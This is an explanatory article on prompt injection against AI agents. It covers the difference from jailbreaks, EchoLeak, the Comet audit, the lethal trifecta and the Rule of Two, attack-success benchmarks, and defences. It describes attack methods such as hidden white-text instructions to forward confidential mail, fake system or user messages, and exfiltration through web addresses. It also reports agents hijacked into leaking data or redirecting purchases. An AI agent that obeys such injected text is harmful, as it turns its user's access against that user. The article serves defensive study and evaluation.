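# Prompt injection against AI agents, and what blocked-attack rates do and do not show

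## What prompt injection is and how it differs from a jailbreak

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. An attacker writes instructions into text that the model will process, and the model acts on them as if they came from someone authorized to give them. Early cases were mostly pranks, such as getting a translation program to produce a taunt instead of a translation. The attacks became more dangerous once developers began connecting models to email accounts, web browsers and payment pages, because a stranger's instructions could then make the software use its owner's access against the owner.

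Developers now publish how often their systems resist such attacks, and some of the rates seem nearly perfect. How informative these rates are depends on what the testers counted as an attack and as a success, which in turn depends on how the software works.

### How an agent works

An agent is a language model connected to tools, which it calls in a loop to carry out a user's task. On its own, a language model only produces text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and generates a continuation, one token at a time. A tool is something the program around the model can do on request, such as searching a mailbox, opening a web page or running a command.

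Suppose a user asks an agent to go through the morning's email and draft replies to any meeting requests. The program first puts the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of the available tools and the user's request into the context window, which is the text the model can take into account at once. The model continues this text with a tool call, a structured request, in this case to fetch the messages that arrived since midnight. The program carries out the request with the user's login and adds the messages to the context window. The model then runs again on the longer text and generates either another tool call, such as one to check the calendar or save a draft, or a closing message to the user.

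*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes two early versions of this design as background to its study of attacks. Toolformer was a model trained to decide which outside service to call, when, and with what arguments. ReAct had the model write out its reasoning alongside its actions and read the result of each action before continuing.

The program, not the model, accesses the mailbox, and it does so with the user's permissions. Anyone who can influence which tool calls the model generates can therefore use those permissions. Text from outside is supposed to influence the model, because an agent that ignored the emails it fetched could not answer them.

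### One sequence of tokens

A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email as one sequence of text, although a person would see them as separate documents by separate authors. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains how developers try to restore these divisions by wrapping each stretch of text in role tags, which label it as system instructions, user message, tool output or the model's own reasoning. OpenAI trains its models to follow a fixed order of trust, with system messages at the top, then developer messages, then user messages, and tool results last. An agent is therefore supposed to use a fetched web page as information but not follow instructions in it.

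But the model has learned this order only from training, and nothing in its design enforces it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who signs as David C, writes that there are no "data" or "instructions" inside the model, only a prediction of the next token from all the text so far. Training a model to prefer some instructions over others, or marking which parts of the text are data, adds a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

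Ye and colleagues tested how strongly role tags affect the way several models internally represent text. They trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to recognise which role tag surrounds a passage. The training passages were identical under every tag, so a probe could learn only the effect of the tag. They then removed the tags from a short conversation about gardening and wrapped all of it in user tags. In the open model gpt-oss-20b, the probes still gave passages written in the style of a model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning and only 2% of being user text. Text that sounded like a user was also still classified mostly as user text when it was inside a tool tag.

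In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the attacks succeeded 2% of the time where the probe measured the least confusion and 70% of the time where it measured the most. This steep correlation between probe readings and behaviour doesn't establish cause, but it fits David C's account that the label on a passage is one of several influences on the model, and that an attacker controls some of the others.

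### Direct and indirect injection

The name dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside, experimenting with OpenAI's GPT-3, asked it to translate a passage into French. The passage itself contained a command to drop the translation and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. It did so again after Goodside put a warning in front of the passage that the text might contain tricks. A day later the programmer Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed calling this prompt injection. (The phrase had turned up in a tweet that May, but it was his post that spread it.)

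Willison had in mind SQL injection, an old attack on databases. If a program pastes a visitor's input directly into a database command, a malicious visitor can type something that rewrites the command. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. Willison hoped for a similar fix for language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note to his post calling this extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current designs. David C thinks there is a good chance that no equivalent fix will ever be found.

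Goodside's experiment was a direct prompt injection, in which the person typing to the model tries to override its higher-priority instructions. Twitter users soon did the same to a recruitment company's bot and got it to reveal its instructions and post absurd threats. The attack did little more than embarrass the company.

Greshake and colleagues asked what happens when the person typing is innocent. In indirect prompt injection, the attack sits in content that the agent reads, and its author is neither the agent's user nor its developer. They described several routes in:

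- The attacker leaves the text on a web page or in a code repository and waits for a model to retrieve it.
- The attacker emails it to someone whose assistant processes incoming mail.
- The attacker gets the victim to copy it from a website and paste it into a chat.

The researchers tested prompt injection through a web page on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which at the time could read whatever page was open in the user's browser. Text on the page steered the chatbot even when it was invisible to the user. They compared letting a model process untrusted text to running untrusted code.

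The damage a prompt injection can do depends on what the agent has access to. David C describes a job applicant's CV with hidden text that tells a recruiter's screening system to approve it. Because the system has a say over who gets an interview, the applicant gets one they don't deserve. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes a similar case, in which an injection in an apartment listing makes the agent recommend that listing whatever the user asked for. It also describes a more harmful case, in which an injection in an email makes an agent with access to the rest of the mailbox send the user's bank statements to the attacker.

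### The comparison with jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model produce what its developer's rules forbid. The standard example is a user who wants instructions for making a weapon and wraps the request in a story to get past the model's refusal. People often use the two terms interchangeably. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, a running collection of his posts on the subject, has argued since March 2024 that they should not: a jailbreak attacks the safety training of a model, whereas prompt injection attacks an application that someone has built on the model. Set against the indirect form, the differences are these:

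| | Jailbreak | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | The user | A third party whose text the agent reads |
| Who suffers the harm | The developer, or outsiders whom the user goes on to hurt | Usually the user or the user's employer |
| Whose wishes the attack violates | The developer's | The user's, and normally the developer's too |
| Whether the requested act looks harmful in itself | Usually yes | Often no |
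| What success does | The model produces forbidden material for the user | The agent uses the user's access for the attacker |

A person who jailbreaks a model gets what they asked for, while the victim of an indirect injection may never learn that someone else gave the model instructions. Willison also argued in March 2024 that injection was the more serious risk. He wrote that most jailbreaks end in an embarrassing screenshot and that he knew of no real crime that had depended on one, while an injected instruction can make an application do anything it is able to do. His point about injection has held up better than his point about jailbreaks, because models have become much more capable since then and a jailbreak that extracts serious help with a crime is now a less remote worry.

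The row about how the act looks is probably the most important one in the table for anyone building or testing a defence. When Anthropic announced new browser protections for Claude Opus 4.5, it gave the hypothetical example of a user who asks the agent to read recent emails and draft replies to meeting requests. One message, apparently from a vendor, contains white text on a white background that tells the agent to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address before drafting the replies. Forwarding email is an ordinary task for an assistant. In Willison's example, a user tells an assistant to find a flight number and forward it to a partner, while an attacker's email tells the same assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to the attacker. Both requests use the same tools in the same order, and neither contains a forbidden word.

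A filter trained to catch jailbreaks, such as disguised requests for napalm recipes, can miss an injected instruction to forward a user's sales figures to an attacker. Whether forwarding the figures is theft depends on who asked for it and whether the user would want it done, and the wording of the request does not settle either question. A model that almost never explains how to build a bomb can still forward the figures when it runs as an agent, so a good score against jailbreaks is weak evidence about injection.

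Prompt injection and jailbreaking overlap, as Willison concedes. Developers often write a chatbot's restrictions into its system prompt, so a user who overrides that prompt has done both at once. Attackers can also use jailbreaking techniques to get past an injection detector, particularly when the detector is a language model.

### Why the labels need checking

Some sources treat jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. Pillar Security, an AI security company, points out that two widely used references do this: the 2025 list of top risks from the security organisation OWASP, and MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI. Some writers go further and call any jailbreak a "direct prompt injection". Ye and colleagues match chat jailbreaks to the direct form and the hijacking of agents to the indirect form, but they count a jailbreak as injection only if the text impersonates a higher-ranking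 role. A user who gets the model to comply by telling it a sad story would not meet that condition.

OpenAI's definition of prompt injection varies between documents. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines it as instructions in external content that aim at something the user did not ask for, which excludes the direct form. *Large-Scale RL Improves Instruction Hierarchy on Frontier LLMs* (2026), a paper on OpenAI's training data for the order of trust, treats both forms as one problem, in which instructions from a lower-ranking role conflict with those from a higher-ranking one. OpenAI reports the two forms separately in its system cards, which describe a model's tests and risks. The card for GPT-5.6 describes the direct form as a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions, and the indirect form as malicious instructions that reach the model through a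 tool. Malicious instructions in pasted text don't fit either description well, because a stranger wrote them and the user delivered them unknowingly.

The distinction between direct and indirect attacks matters because the results differ widely. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, a 3 August update to the card put the failure rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of three models in that family, at about 0.05% for direct attacks. The average for indirect attacks was 3.77%, some 75 times as high. The two tests used different attacks, so the ratio doesn't cleanly measure how much harder the indirect problem is. But a reader who saw only "99.95% of prompt injections blocked" would be seeing the result for direct attacks, which matter less to someone giving an agent access to their mailbox.

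### Attack success rate and blocked-attack rate

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. The blocked-attack rate is one minus the ASR. Both need a unit of counting, usually the attempt or the scenario. A scenario is one test case, consisting of a user task, a place for the attacker's text, and a harmful action that counts as success.

Suppose a tester writes 10 scenarios and makes 20 attempts on each, for 200 attempts in all. Six attempts succeed, across three scenarios. If the tester counts attempts, the attack success rate is 6 out of 200, or 3%, and the tester can report that the agent blocked 97% of attacks. If the tester counts scenarios, the same results give a blocked-attack rate of 70%, because at least one attempt succeeded in 3 of the 10.

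A blocked-attack rate also depends on what counts as a successful attack. Ye and colleagues ran 100 attacks on an agent that had to summarise a web page and had access to a file of secrets. They counted an attack as successful only when the agent uploaded the file to a remote server. Ordinary injections, written as a fake user command, succeeded 0 to 2% of the time on most of the models and 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b. Under that rule, an attack would count as blocked even if the agent tried to upload the file but got the command wrong. The blocked attacks therefore include every attack that failed for any reason, not only those that a defence stopped.

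In the same announcement, Anthropic says it computed the rate over attacks. An automated attacker had 100 attempts at each test environment, and 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with the new protections switched on, so 98.6% were blocked. These figures do not show the share of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded, which is what matters to an attacker with time to keep trying. Anthropic wrote that a rate of 1% "still represents meaningful risk".

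## How text on a page becomes an action in someone's account

An attacker who writes an instruction into an email has no access to the recipient's account. The instruction can affect the account only if the agent fetches the email, the model acts on the text, the program carries out the resulting tool call, and an outside service accepts the request.

Anthropic describes a hypothetical vendor email with hidden text that instructs an agent to forward every message containing the word "confidential".

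### Getting the text in front of the model

To place the text, the attacker needs only an address that accepts mail from strangers and a message ordinary enough to pass the spam filter. This one has no attachment or malicious code, so conventional mail security has little to find. The hidden text must also remain when the formatted email is converted into the model's input. White text on a white background remains if the program extracts the message's text, because colour affects only how the text is displayed. An agent that worked from screenshots would receive a blank area.

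The payload is the attacker's text or image as the agent receives it. A browser agent can encounter a payload in many places besides a mailbox. Anthropic lists web pages, embedded documents, advertisements and the scripts a page loads.

The payload does nothing until the agent retrieves it. In the example, retrieval is close to certain because the user asked the agent to read recent emails and the vendor's message is recent. It is less certain when an assistant searches the mailbox for messages relevant to a question, because the attacker has to guess what the user will ask about. A message that touches on many subjects is more likely to be retrieved.

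### Why the model follows it

By now the context window holds the system prompt, the user's request and the vendor's message, and the attack continues only if the hidden text influences what the model generates next strongly enough. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that language models are useful because they follow instructions in text. They will follow instructions from the user, and often from anyone else whose text enters the context window. The outcome also varies from run to run, so an email that fails once may work on a later attempt.

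David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues that the standard fix for SQL injection works because a database already distinguishes commands from data, so the engineer only has to keep them apart. He cites memory tagging in ARM processors as another fix of this kind. A language model has no existing boundary between commands and data for the engineer to enforce.

He accepts that detection, training and marking can make an attack harder. But he is wary of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. He also tells buyers to beware of any product whose vendor claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

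He worries that developers who believe the analogy will expect a complete fix and design their systems accordingly. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites, and it took a decade of breaches before better defaults made the attacks rare. He fears a similar wave as companies build language models into most of their applications.

This argument explains why no developer can guarantee that a model will ignore the vendor's hidden text, but it doesn't predict how often an attack will work. Training might still make it rare for a model to follow such text, and only testing can establish how rare.

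### Why the mail server accepts the request

If the model acts on the hidden text, it generates a tool call to search the mailbox for "confidential" and, once the results are in the context window, further calls to forward the messages. For this to work, the agent must have tools for both searching and forwarding, the model must get the address and format right, and the program must run the calls without, for instance, asking the user to confirm them. The user in Anthropic's example wanted only drafts, so an agent that could read mail and save drafts but not send anything would have done everything the user asked, and the attack would have failed at the forwarding step.

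Otherwise the request goes to the mail server with the user's login attached. The server checks that the login is valid and that the account may forward messages, and both are true. It receives no record of what the user asked for or that the vendor's email prompted the forwarding, so it cannot check whether the user wanted the messages forwarded. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the same point about business systems in general, that a valid credential may give access to a system but does not establish which actions someone has authorised.

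Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. A program with extensive permissions (the deputy) acts on a request from someone with fewer, doing something that person could not do themselves. The vendor cannot search the user's mailbox, but after reading the vendor's email, the agent uses the user's permissions to search it for the vendor's benefit.

Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making the program check who is asking and use only that person's permissions. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because the same check is not available inside them. All the text in the context window influences the next tool call, and the call carries no reliable record of whose words led to it. He therefore advises developers to work out the worst an attacker could do with direct use of the agent's tools, and to limit those tools with ordinary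 code that does not depend on a model's judgement. If the remaining risk is intolerable, a language model may be the wrong technology for the job.

He also passes on a simple rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista on X: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, the rule would leave the agent in the example with no privileges in the mailbox once it had opened the vendor's message, because the vendor has none there. The forwarding would fail, but so would opening the next email and saving a draft, which the user did ask for. The rule is sound, but an email assistant that followed it strictly could do very little after its first message from a stranger.

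### What the user sees

In the example, the agent forwards the confidential messages and then drafts the replies the user asked for. The messages are already gone by then, but completing the task helps hide the theft. A user who notices nothing will not warn colleagues or disconnect the agent, and the attacker can use the same route again. Testers who count an attack as a success only if it goes unnoticed will report a lower success rate than testers who count every theft.

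Warnings can come too late to help. Zenity Labs, a security research group, demonstrated an attack on Comet, the AI search company Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent. In one version of the attack, Comet displayed a warning only after it had sent the user's data. In another, which ran in the background, it displayed no warning. According to CyberScoop, a related attack could take over a password manager the user was signed in to, changing settings and extracting secrets while the user saw harmless-looking output.

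### EchoLeak and the Comet audit

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their organisation's documents and messages. In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, told Microsoft about an attack on Copilot that it named EchoLeak. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account.

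The entry point was a single email, which anyone outside the organisation could send. Copilot's authority was its access to the recipient's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats. When the recipient later asked Copilot a work question, it retrieved the attacker's email along with other material. Following the instructions in the email, the model took the most sensitive information from its context window and put it in a web address in its answer. The application displaying the answer contacted this address automatically, which sent the information to the attacker's server.

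Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak*, an academic case study, that Copilot could not send email. The attack sent data out through an application that loaded outside content. Removing an agent's ability to send email, which would have stopped the vendor's email, therefore blocks only the most obvious way to get data out. The employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image, in an answer that didn't mention the attacker's email. Microsoft had several protections, including a classifier for injected instructions, and the attack got past all of them.

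Ravia calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares the outside email to a program with few privileges that gets a more privileged program, the "confused deputy", to open files for it.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published it on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the public catalogue of security flaws. The catalogue entry, in the copy kept by GCVE (2025), lists no exploitation, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world case of its kind, but "real-world" here refers to the product, since nobody is known to have used the flaw in a crime. Ravia claims it was the first "zero-click" attack on a major AI application, meaning that the victim did not have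 to click on anything or point the assistant at a malicious page. Willison called it an extended variant of attacks already found in a dozen products. Aim also sells protection against such attacks, which is a reason to treat Ravia's larger claims with caution, but not to doubt that the flaw existed, since Microsoft itself catalogued it.

Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack its Comet browser before launch. The firm did so in April 2025 and published its findings in February 2026 as *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet*. The attacks it describes all follow the same outline. The user asked the agent to summarise a web page that the attacker controlled. The agent had the same access to the user's logged-in Gmail session as the user did, and it sent the user's emails to the attacker's server.

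The auditors first mapped where data could travel. They divided the system into the user's machine, with its cookies and browsing data, and Perplexity's servers, which hosted the chat and agent sessions. Then they looked for tools that connected the two, such as those for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching its history. They built five working attacks by presenting instructions in four ways: as a necessary step in summarising the page, as a security check, as a system message, or as a message from the user. The fake system and user messages exploit a model's tendency to judge a passage's role by how it sounds, which Ye and colleagues measured with their probes.

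One attack worked only with the accidental spelling mistakes in its text. When the auditors corrected them, the agent recognised the message as fraudulent and did not act on it. A tester who had tried only the corrected version would have recorded the attack as blocked.

The Trail of Bits audit shows that these attacks were possible on the browser before its launch, but it gives no success rates. Perplexity's security lead credits the firm with helping to close the gaps in time. Other gaps remained. *Agentic Browser Security*, published by Brave, which makes a competing browser, describes an attack in which a comment on a Reddit page led Comet into the user's Perplexity account and then to Gmail. The Zenity attack began with a calendar invitation and reached files stored on the user's computer. Perplexity changed the browser's code to block the agent's access to local files, and Zenity confirmed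 in February 2026 that the attack no longer worked.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

EchoLeak and the attacks in the Comet audit all relied on the agent having access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Willison named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025. An agent with all three can leak data to whoever wrote the untrusted content, and Willison advises users to avoid the combination.

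Users can easily combine these three capabilities by accident. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, encourages people to mix tools from different sources. One tool that used it, for the code-hosting site GitHub, provided all three capabilities. It could read public issues, which anyone can file, read private repositories, and publish proposed changes in a way that exposed the private material. Vendors have usually responded to reports of such attacks by blocking the route the data took out. Willison objects that they cannot do this for users who combine tools themselves.

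Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on the trifecta. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a booking or a bank balance. If a task needs all three properties, the agent should not run on its own, and a person or some other reliable check must approve its actions. Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message containing an instruction to send the inbox to an attacker. The developer can restrict the assistant to mail from trusted senders (removing A), keep it away from real private data (removing B), or let it send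 mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (removing C).

The two frameworks differ on an agent that reads mail and makes payments. Suppose a small company has an agent that reads the inbox and pays invoices by bank transfer, but cannot send email or browse the web. An attacker sends a message with an injected instruction to pay the next invoice into a different account. The agent has private data and untrusted content, but a bank transfer can carry little data out beyond the few words that fit in a payment reference. Someone checking only for the trifecta could easily conclude that the agent was safe, but the attacker would still get the money. In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison acknowledged that his trifecta covers only data theft and welcomed Meta's inclusion of state changes for this reason.

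Under Meta's rule, the transfer counts as property C, so the agent has all three and may not pay unsupervised. The same test applied to that agent and three alternatives gives these results:

| Design | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads all mail, pays unsupervised | Two of three, setting aside the payment reference | A, B and C: not allowed | Redirect a payment |
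| Reads all mail, pays after the user confirms | Two of three | A and B: allowed | Get the user to approve a false payee |
| Reads mail from known suppliers only, pays unsupervised | One of three | B and C: allowed | Redirect a payment from a supplier's hacked mailbox |
| Reads only a public invoice address, pays from a small prepaid balance | One of three | A and C, if the balance is not a "sensitive system": allowed | Spend the balance |

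The prepaid design exposes a weakness in the rule. A developer might reasonably decide that a small balance is neither private data nor a sensitive system. The rule would then let the agent run without supervision, even though any stranger who emails it can try to spend the money. Willison later added a note to his post objecting that Meta's diagram marks the combination of untrustworthy input and state changes as safe, when it can do harm even without private data. It seems safer to read the rule as treating every means of payment as a sensitive system, which would close the gap by requiring supervision for any agent that makes payments based on strangers' emails.

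Meta's example of a paying agent is a travel assistant, which must ask for human confirmation before making a reservation or paying a deposit. Meta concedes that a user may approve such a request blindly and that an agent can satisfy the rule and still fail. Meta also lets an agent change configuration partway through a session. For instance, an agent might search the web first, then lose the ability to communicate before it opens any internal system. The invoice agent can't do this, because it has to read a stranger's invoice before it pays.

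### Conditions that raise the success rate

Both frameworks identify risky designs, but neither predicts how often attacks on those designs will succeed. In *Who Pays the Price?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the conditions of an attack one at a time to see which ones mattered. Their benchmark, StakeBench, runs agents in a simulated online shop. In the main tests of indirect injection, the attacker can write only what a reviewer or seller could write, such as reviews, ratings and product details. The researchers tested two browser agents, BrowserUse and NanoBrowser, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran every case three times. Indirect injections succeeded in 42% to 69% of runs, depending on the agent and model.

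Injections worked best when their goal resembled the user's. In one set of tests, the user wanted to buy a product and the injected text steered the agent to a different purchase.

| Injected goal | Attack success, BrowserUse | Attack success, NanoBrowser |
|---|---|---|
| Buy another product in the same category | 71% | 79% |
| Buy a product in a different category | 31% | 28% |
| Do something other than buy | 6% | 28% |

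The attack was also harder to notice when the injected goal resembled the user's task. When the goal was to buy a product from the same category, the user's task went off course in only 13% of runs on BrowserUse and 8% on NanoBrowser, compared with 28% and 49% when the goal was not a purchase. Wang and colleagues use the term "stealthy parasitism" for attacks that succeed while the user's task is still completed. The same effect probably helps the attack in the vendor's email, since forwarding messages and drafting replies are both email tasks, though the experiment covered only shopping. Some of the shopping tasks also allowed the agent to buy a substitute if the reviews recommended one. In those cases an injected instruction is hard to distinguish from a dishonest review, and part of the high success rate may come from agents doing roughly what the user had permitted.

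The researchers took a malicious review written to make the agent cancel a purchase and paired it with a star rating that either matched its negative tone or contradicted it. The contradictory rating cut the attack's success rate against GPT-5 from 56% to 19%, but the rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash was 86% with either rating. GPT-5's apparent cross-checking offers little protection in practice, because the person who writes a review also chooses its rating and can make the two agree.

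In a smaller experiment, the researchers added false promotional claims to the picture of one pack of cola and left the page's text unchanged. The agent then chose that pack in 77% of runs, up from 10%. When they also gave the pack a low rating, the agent chose it in 23% of runs, still more than the original 10%.

The agent's starting point also made a large difference. With BrowserUse, attacks succeeded in 70.8% of runs when the agent began at the shop's home page and in 97.2% when it began at the injected instruction. After inspecting the runs, Wang and colleagues concluded that the agent had fewer chances to get lost or stuck in the second case, and was no more susceptible to the attack. If it was equally susceptible in both cases, the two figures imply that it reached the instruction in about 73% of the runs that began at the home page. The other 27% would count as blocked attacks, although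 no defence had stopped them.

Wang and colleagues infer that their rates are a lower bound on the danger to a more capable agent, because it would reach the payload more often. This holds only if the newer agent is just as susceptible once it reaches the payload. Both models in the study date from 2025, and developers have since trained their successors to resist injection. An agent's success rate on ordinary tasks should be reported with its blocked-attack rate, because an agent that rarely completes ordinary tasks will also rarely complete the task an attacker gives it.

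## The defences and how each one fails

A developer can try to stop the vendor's hidden instruction at several points. A classifier can examine the email before the agent reads it. Training can make the model less likely to follow the instruction. If the model follows it anyway, the program can check the resulting tool call, ask the user to approve it, or refuse it under a fixed rule. Any of these defences can reduce utility, the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes.

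### Classifiers on incoming content

A classifier is a second model that receives a web page or email before the agent does and labels it safe or malicious. *BrowseSafe* (Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues, 2025) describes one for browser agents. Perplexity hosts the model for anyone to download. The developer marks every tool that can return text written by outsiders, such as those that fetch pages, emails or calendar events. When the agent uses a marked tool, the system checks the raw content rather than any AI-written summary, because an injection might already have influenced the summary. The system splits long pages into chunks and classifies them in parallel. If it flags any chunk, it withholds the whole page and gives the agent a notice in its place that the content was blocked. The notice omits the details of the attack, partly so that an attacker cannot learn from the agent's answer.

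The researchers tested BrowseSafe on 3,680 pages. Many of the harmless ones contained hidden text and other features that resemble attacks. With the threshold set to flag about 1% of harmless pages, BrowseSafe caught 84% of the injections and took less than a second per page. Claude Sonnet 4.5, used as a classifier with reasoning switched on, caught about 80% but took 23 seconds or more. PromptGuard-2, a small open classifier that runs on an ordinary processor, caught only 22%. The comparison favours BrowseSafe because the researchers had trained it on pages from the same benchmark. They expect most of the other models would match or beat it after the same training. The benchmark tests only whether a classifier recognises an injection, and some of the injections that classifiers missed would have failed against the agent anyway.

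Classifiers typically fail on attacks unlike those in their training data. Zhang and colleagues retrained BrowseSafe several times, leaving out a different kind of example each time, and measured its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are correct. The score held up on unfamiliar websites, but it fell from 0.905 to 0.863 on unfamiliar types of attack and to 0.788 when the attacker put the text in an unfamiliar part of the page. Across more than 20 classifiers, average accuracy was 85% on blunt commands and 75% on instructions worded like ordinary business text. The classifiers also did better on hidden text than on visible text, so the vendor's white-on-white instruction would be one of the easier cases. BrowseSafe doesn't handle images, so it would miss a false claim printed on a picture of a product.

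A classifier that reads screenshots can cover images too. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes one for Operator, a browser agent released in January 2025. This monitor paused the agent when it detected a suspected injection on the screen. It caught 76 of 77 attacks from OpenAI's own testing sessions and flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. OpenAI reports that it raised the share caught from 79% to 99% in a day after one session turned up new attacks. The quick repair is useful, but 79% is probably the better guide to how the monitor would do against the next new attack.

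Blocking an attack can also prevent the agent from completing the user's task. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested PromptGuard with a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated office, chat, travel and banking tasks. One of the attacks, ChatInject, imitates the tags that mark who wrote each part of the context window. It succeeded 46% of the time against the unprotected agent and 0.24% of the time with PromptGuard, a blocked-attack rate of 99.76%. But the protected agent completed the user's task in only 16% of runs, compared with 32% with no defence. PromptGuard discards the entire tool result when it flags one, including the information the user needs.

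A utility test without attacks would not have revealed this drawback, because on clean data the agent completed 64% of its tasks with PromptGuard and 62% without it. The protection also varied by attack. Another attack, which imitates the descriptions of the agent's tools, still succeeded 31% of the time with PromptGuard in place. An attacker who cannot take over an agent behind such a filter can still sabotage its work by taking a document the user needs and adding text that triggers the filter.

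### Training the model to ignore injected instructions

The easiest way to make a model less likely to follow an injection is to change the prompt. "Spotlighting" marks text from outside sources, and "sandwiching" repeats the user's request after that text. In tests by He et al. on Qwen3-4B, sandwiching cut the average success rate of five attacks from 33% to 17%, while spotlighting cut it only to 29%.

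In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) reported worse results in simulated banking tasks. Attacks hijacked nine unprotected open models in 82% to 100% of 576 scenarios. The researchers tried six prompt changes and filters, nearly all of which failed. Sandwiching didn't appear to help one model, whose hijack rate rose by about one percentage point. That is only about six scenarios, too few to conclude that sandwiching did harm.

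Developers of large models also train them to follow an order of trust, called the instruction hierarchy, in which tool results rank last. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), Wallace and colleagues proposed the first such training method in 2024. They generated examples in which instructions from three levels of trust conflicted, and trained GPT-3.5 on them to prioritize the higher level.

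The hierarchy can fail if a role tag is wrong. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that training gives extra influence to anything inside a high-ranking tag, so the software around the model must label each source correctly. Even when every label is right, the model can still follow the lower-ranking instruction, as commercial models did in several evaluations cited in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026).

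Results from tests of the hierarchy may not apply to agents. According to *IH-Benchmark* (2026), an earlier test called IHEval includes tool results but supplies the tool calls ready-made, so the model never chooses an action itself. He et al. tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which has hierarchy training, as an agent, and their five fixed attacks succeeded 47% of the time on average. The model is small and dates from 2025, so this is weak evidence about OpenAI's current flagship models, but it shows that a model with hierarchy training can still be easy to hijack.

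Developers also train models on attacks that have already worked. An automated tool attacks the model in a simulated environment, and the developer then trains the model to complete the user's tasks without following the injections that succeeded. One might expect the tool that finds the most attacks to produce the strongest defence.

He and colleagues tested this assumption with two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to improve a model that writes injections. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen3-4B on each set of injections, and tried three new attacks on both copies in 40 new tasks. The highest success rate among the three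 attacks was 47.5% against the copy trained on PISmith's injections and 27.5% against the copy trained on RL-Hammer's, so the tool that found more attacks produced the weaker defence.

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* gives these results as 19 hijacked tasks against 11. It also reports that the researchers chose those 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model. The rates therefore describe known weak spots and would be lower on typical tasks. The finding is also less certain than the eight-task gap suggests. The researchers repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, and with a second training method, in which the model copies recorded examples of correct behaviour. PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defence in two of the three further comparisons and the stronger one in the third,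 and the difference was never more than two tasks.

He and colleagues think the cause is repetition. Once an attack tool finds a technique that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can earn its reward by reusing that technique on task after task. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording. RL-Hammer's developers found that their tool could satisfy its variety measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

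To check this explanation, the researchers had a language model describe the technique behind each successful injection, then reduced the descriptions to a list of recurring techniques. Another model scored, from 0 to 1, how fully this list explained attacks from outside the collection. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stopped improving early in its run. The researchers have not compared these scores with human judgements, and they do not claim that repetition is the only cause.

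PIPETTE's attack tool gets an extra reward for each successful attack, equal to one minus this score, so an attack that uses an unfamiliar technique earns more than one that repeats a known one. The tool succeeded on 71% of the practice tasks, slightly more than PISmith, and training on its attacks gave a worst case of 20%, better than either rival. So collecting many attacks does no harm if the techniques vary. A developer who reports training on thousands of successful attacks should also report how many techniques those attacks cover.

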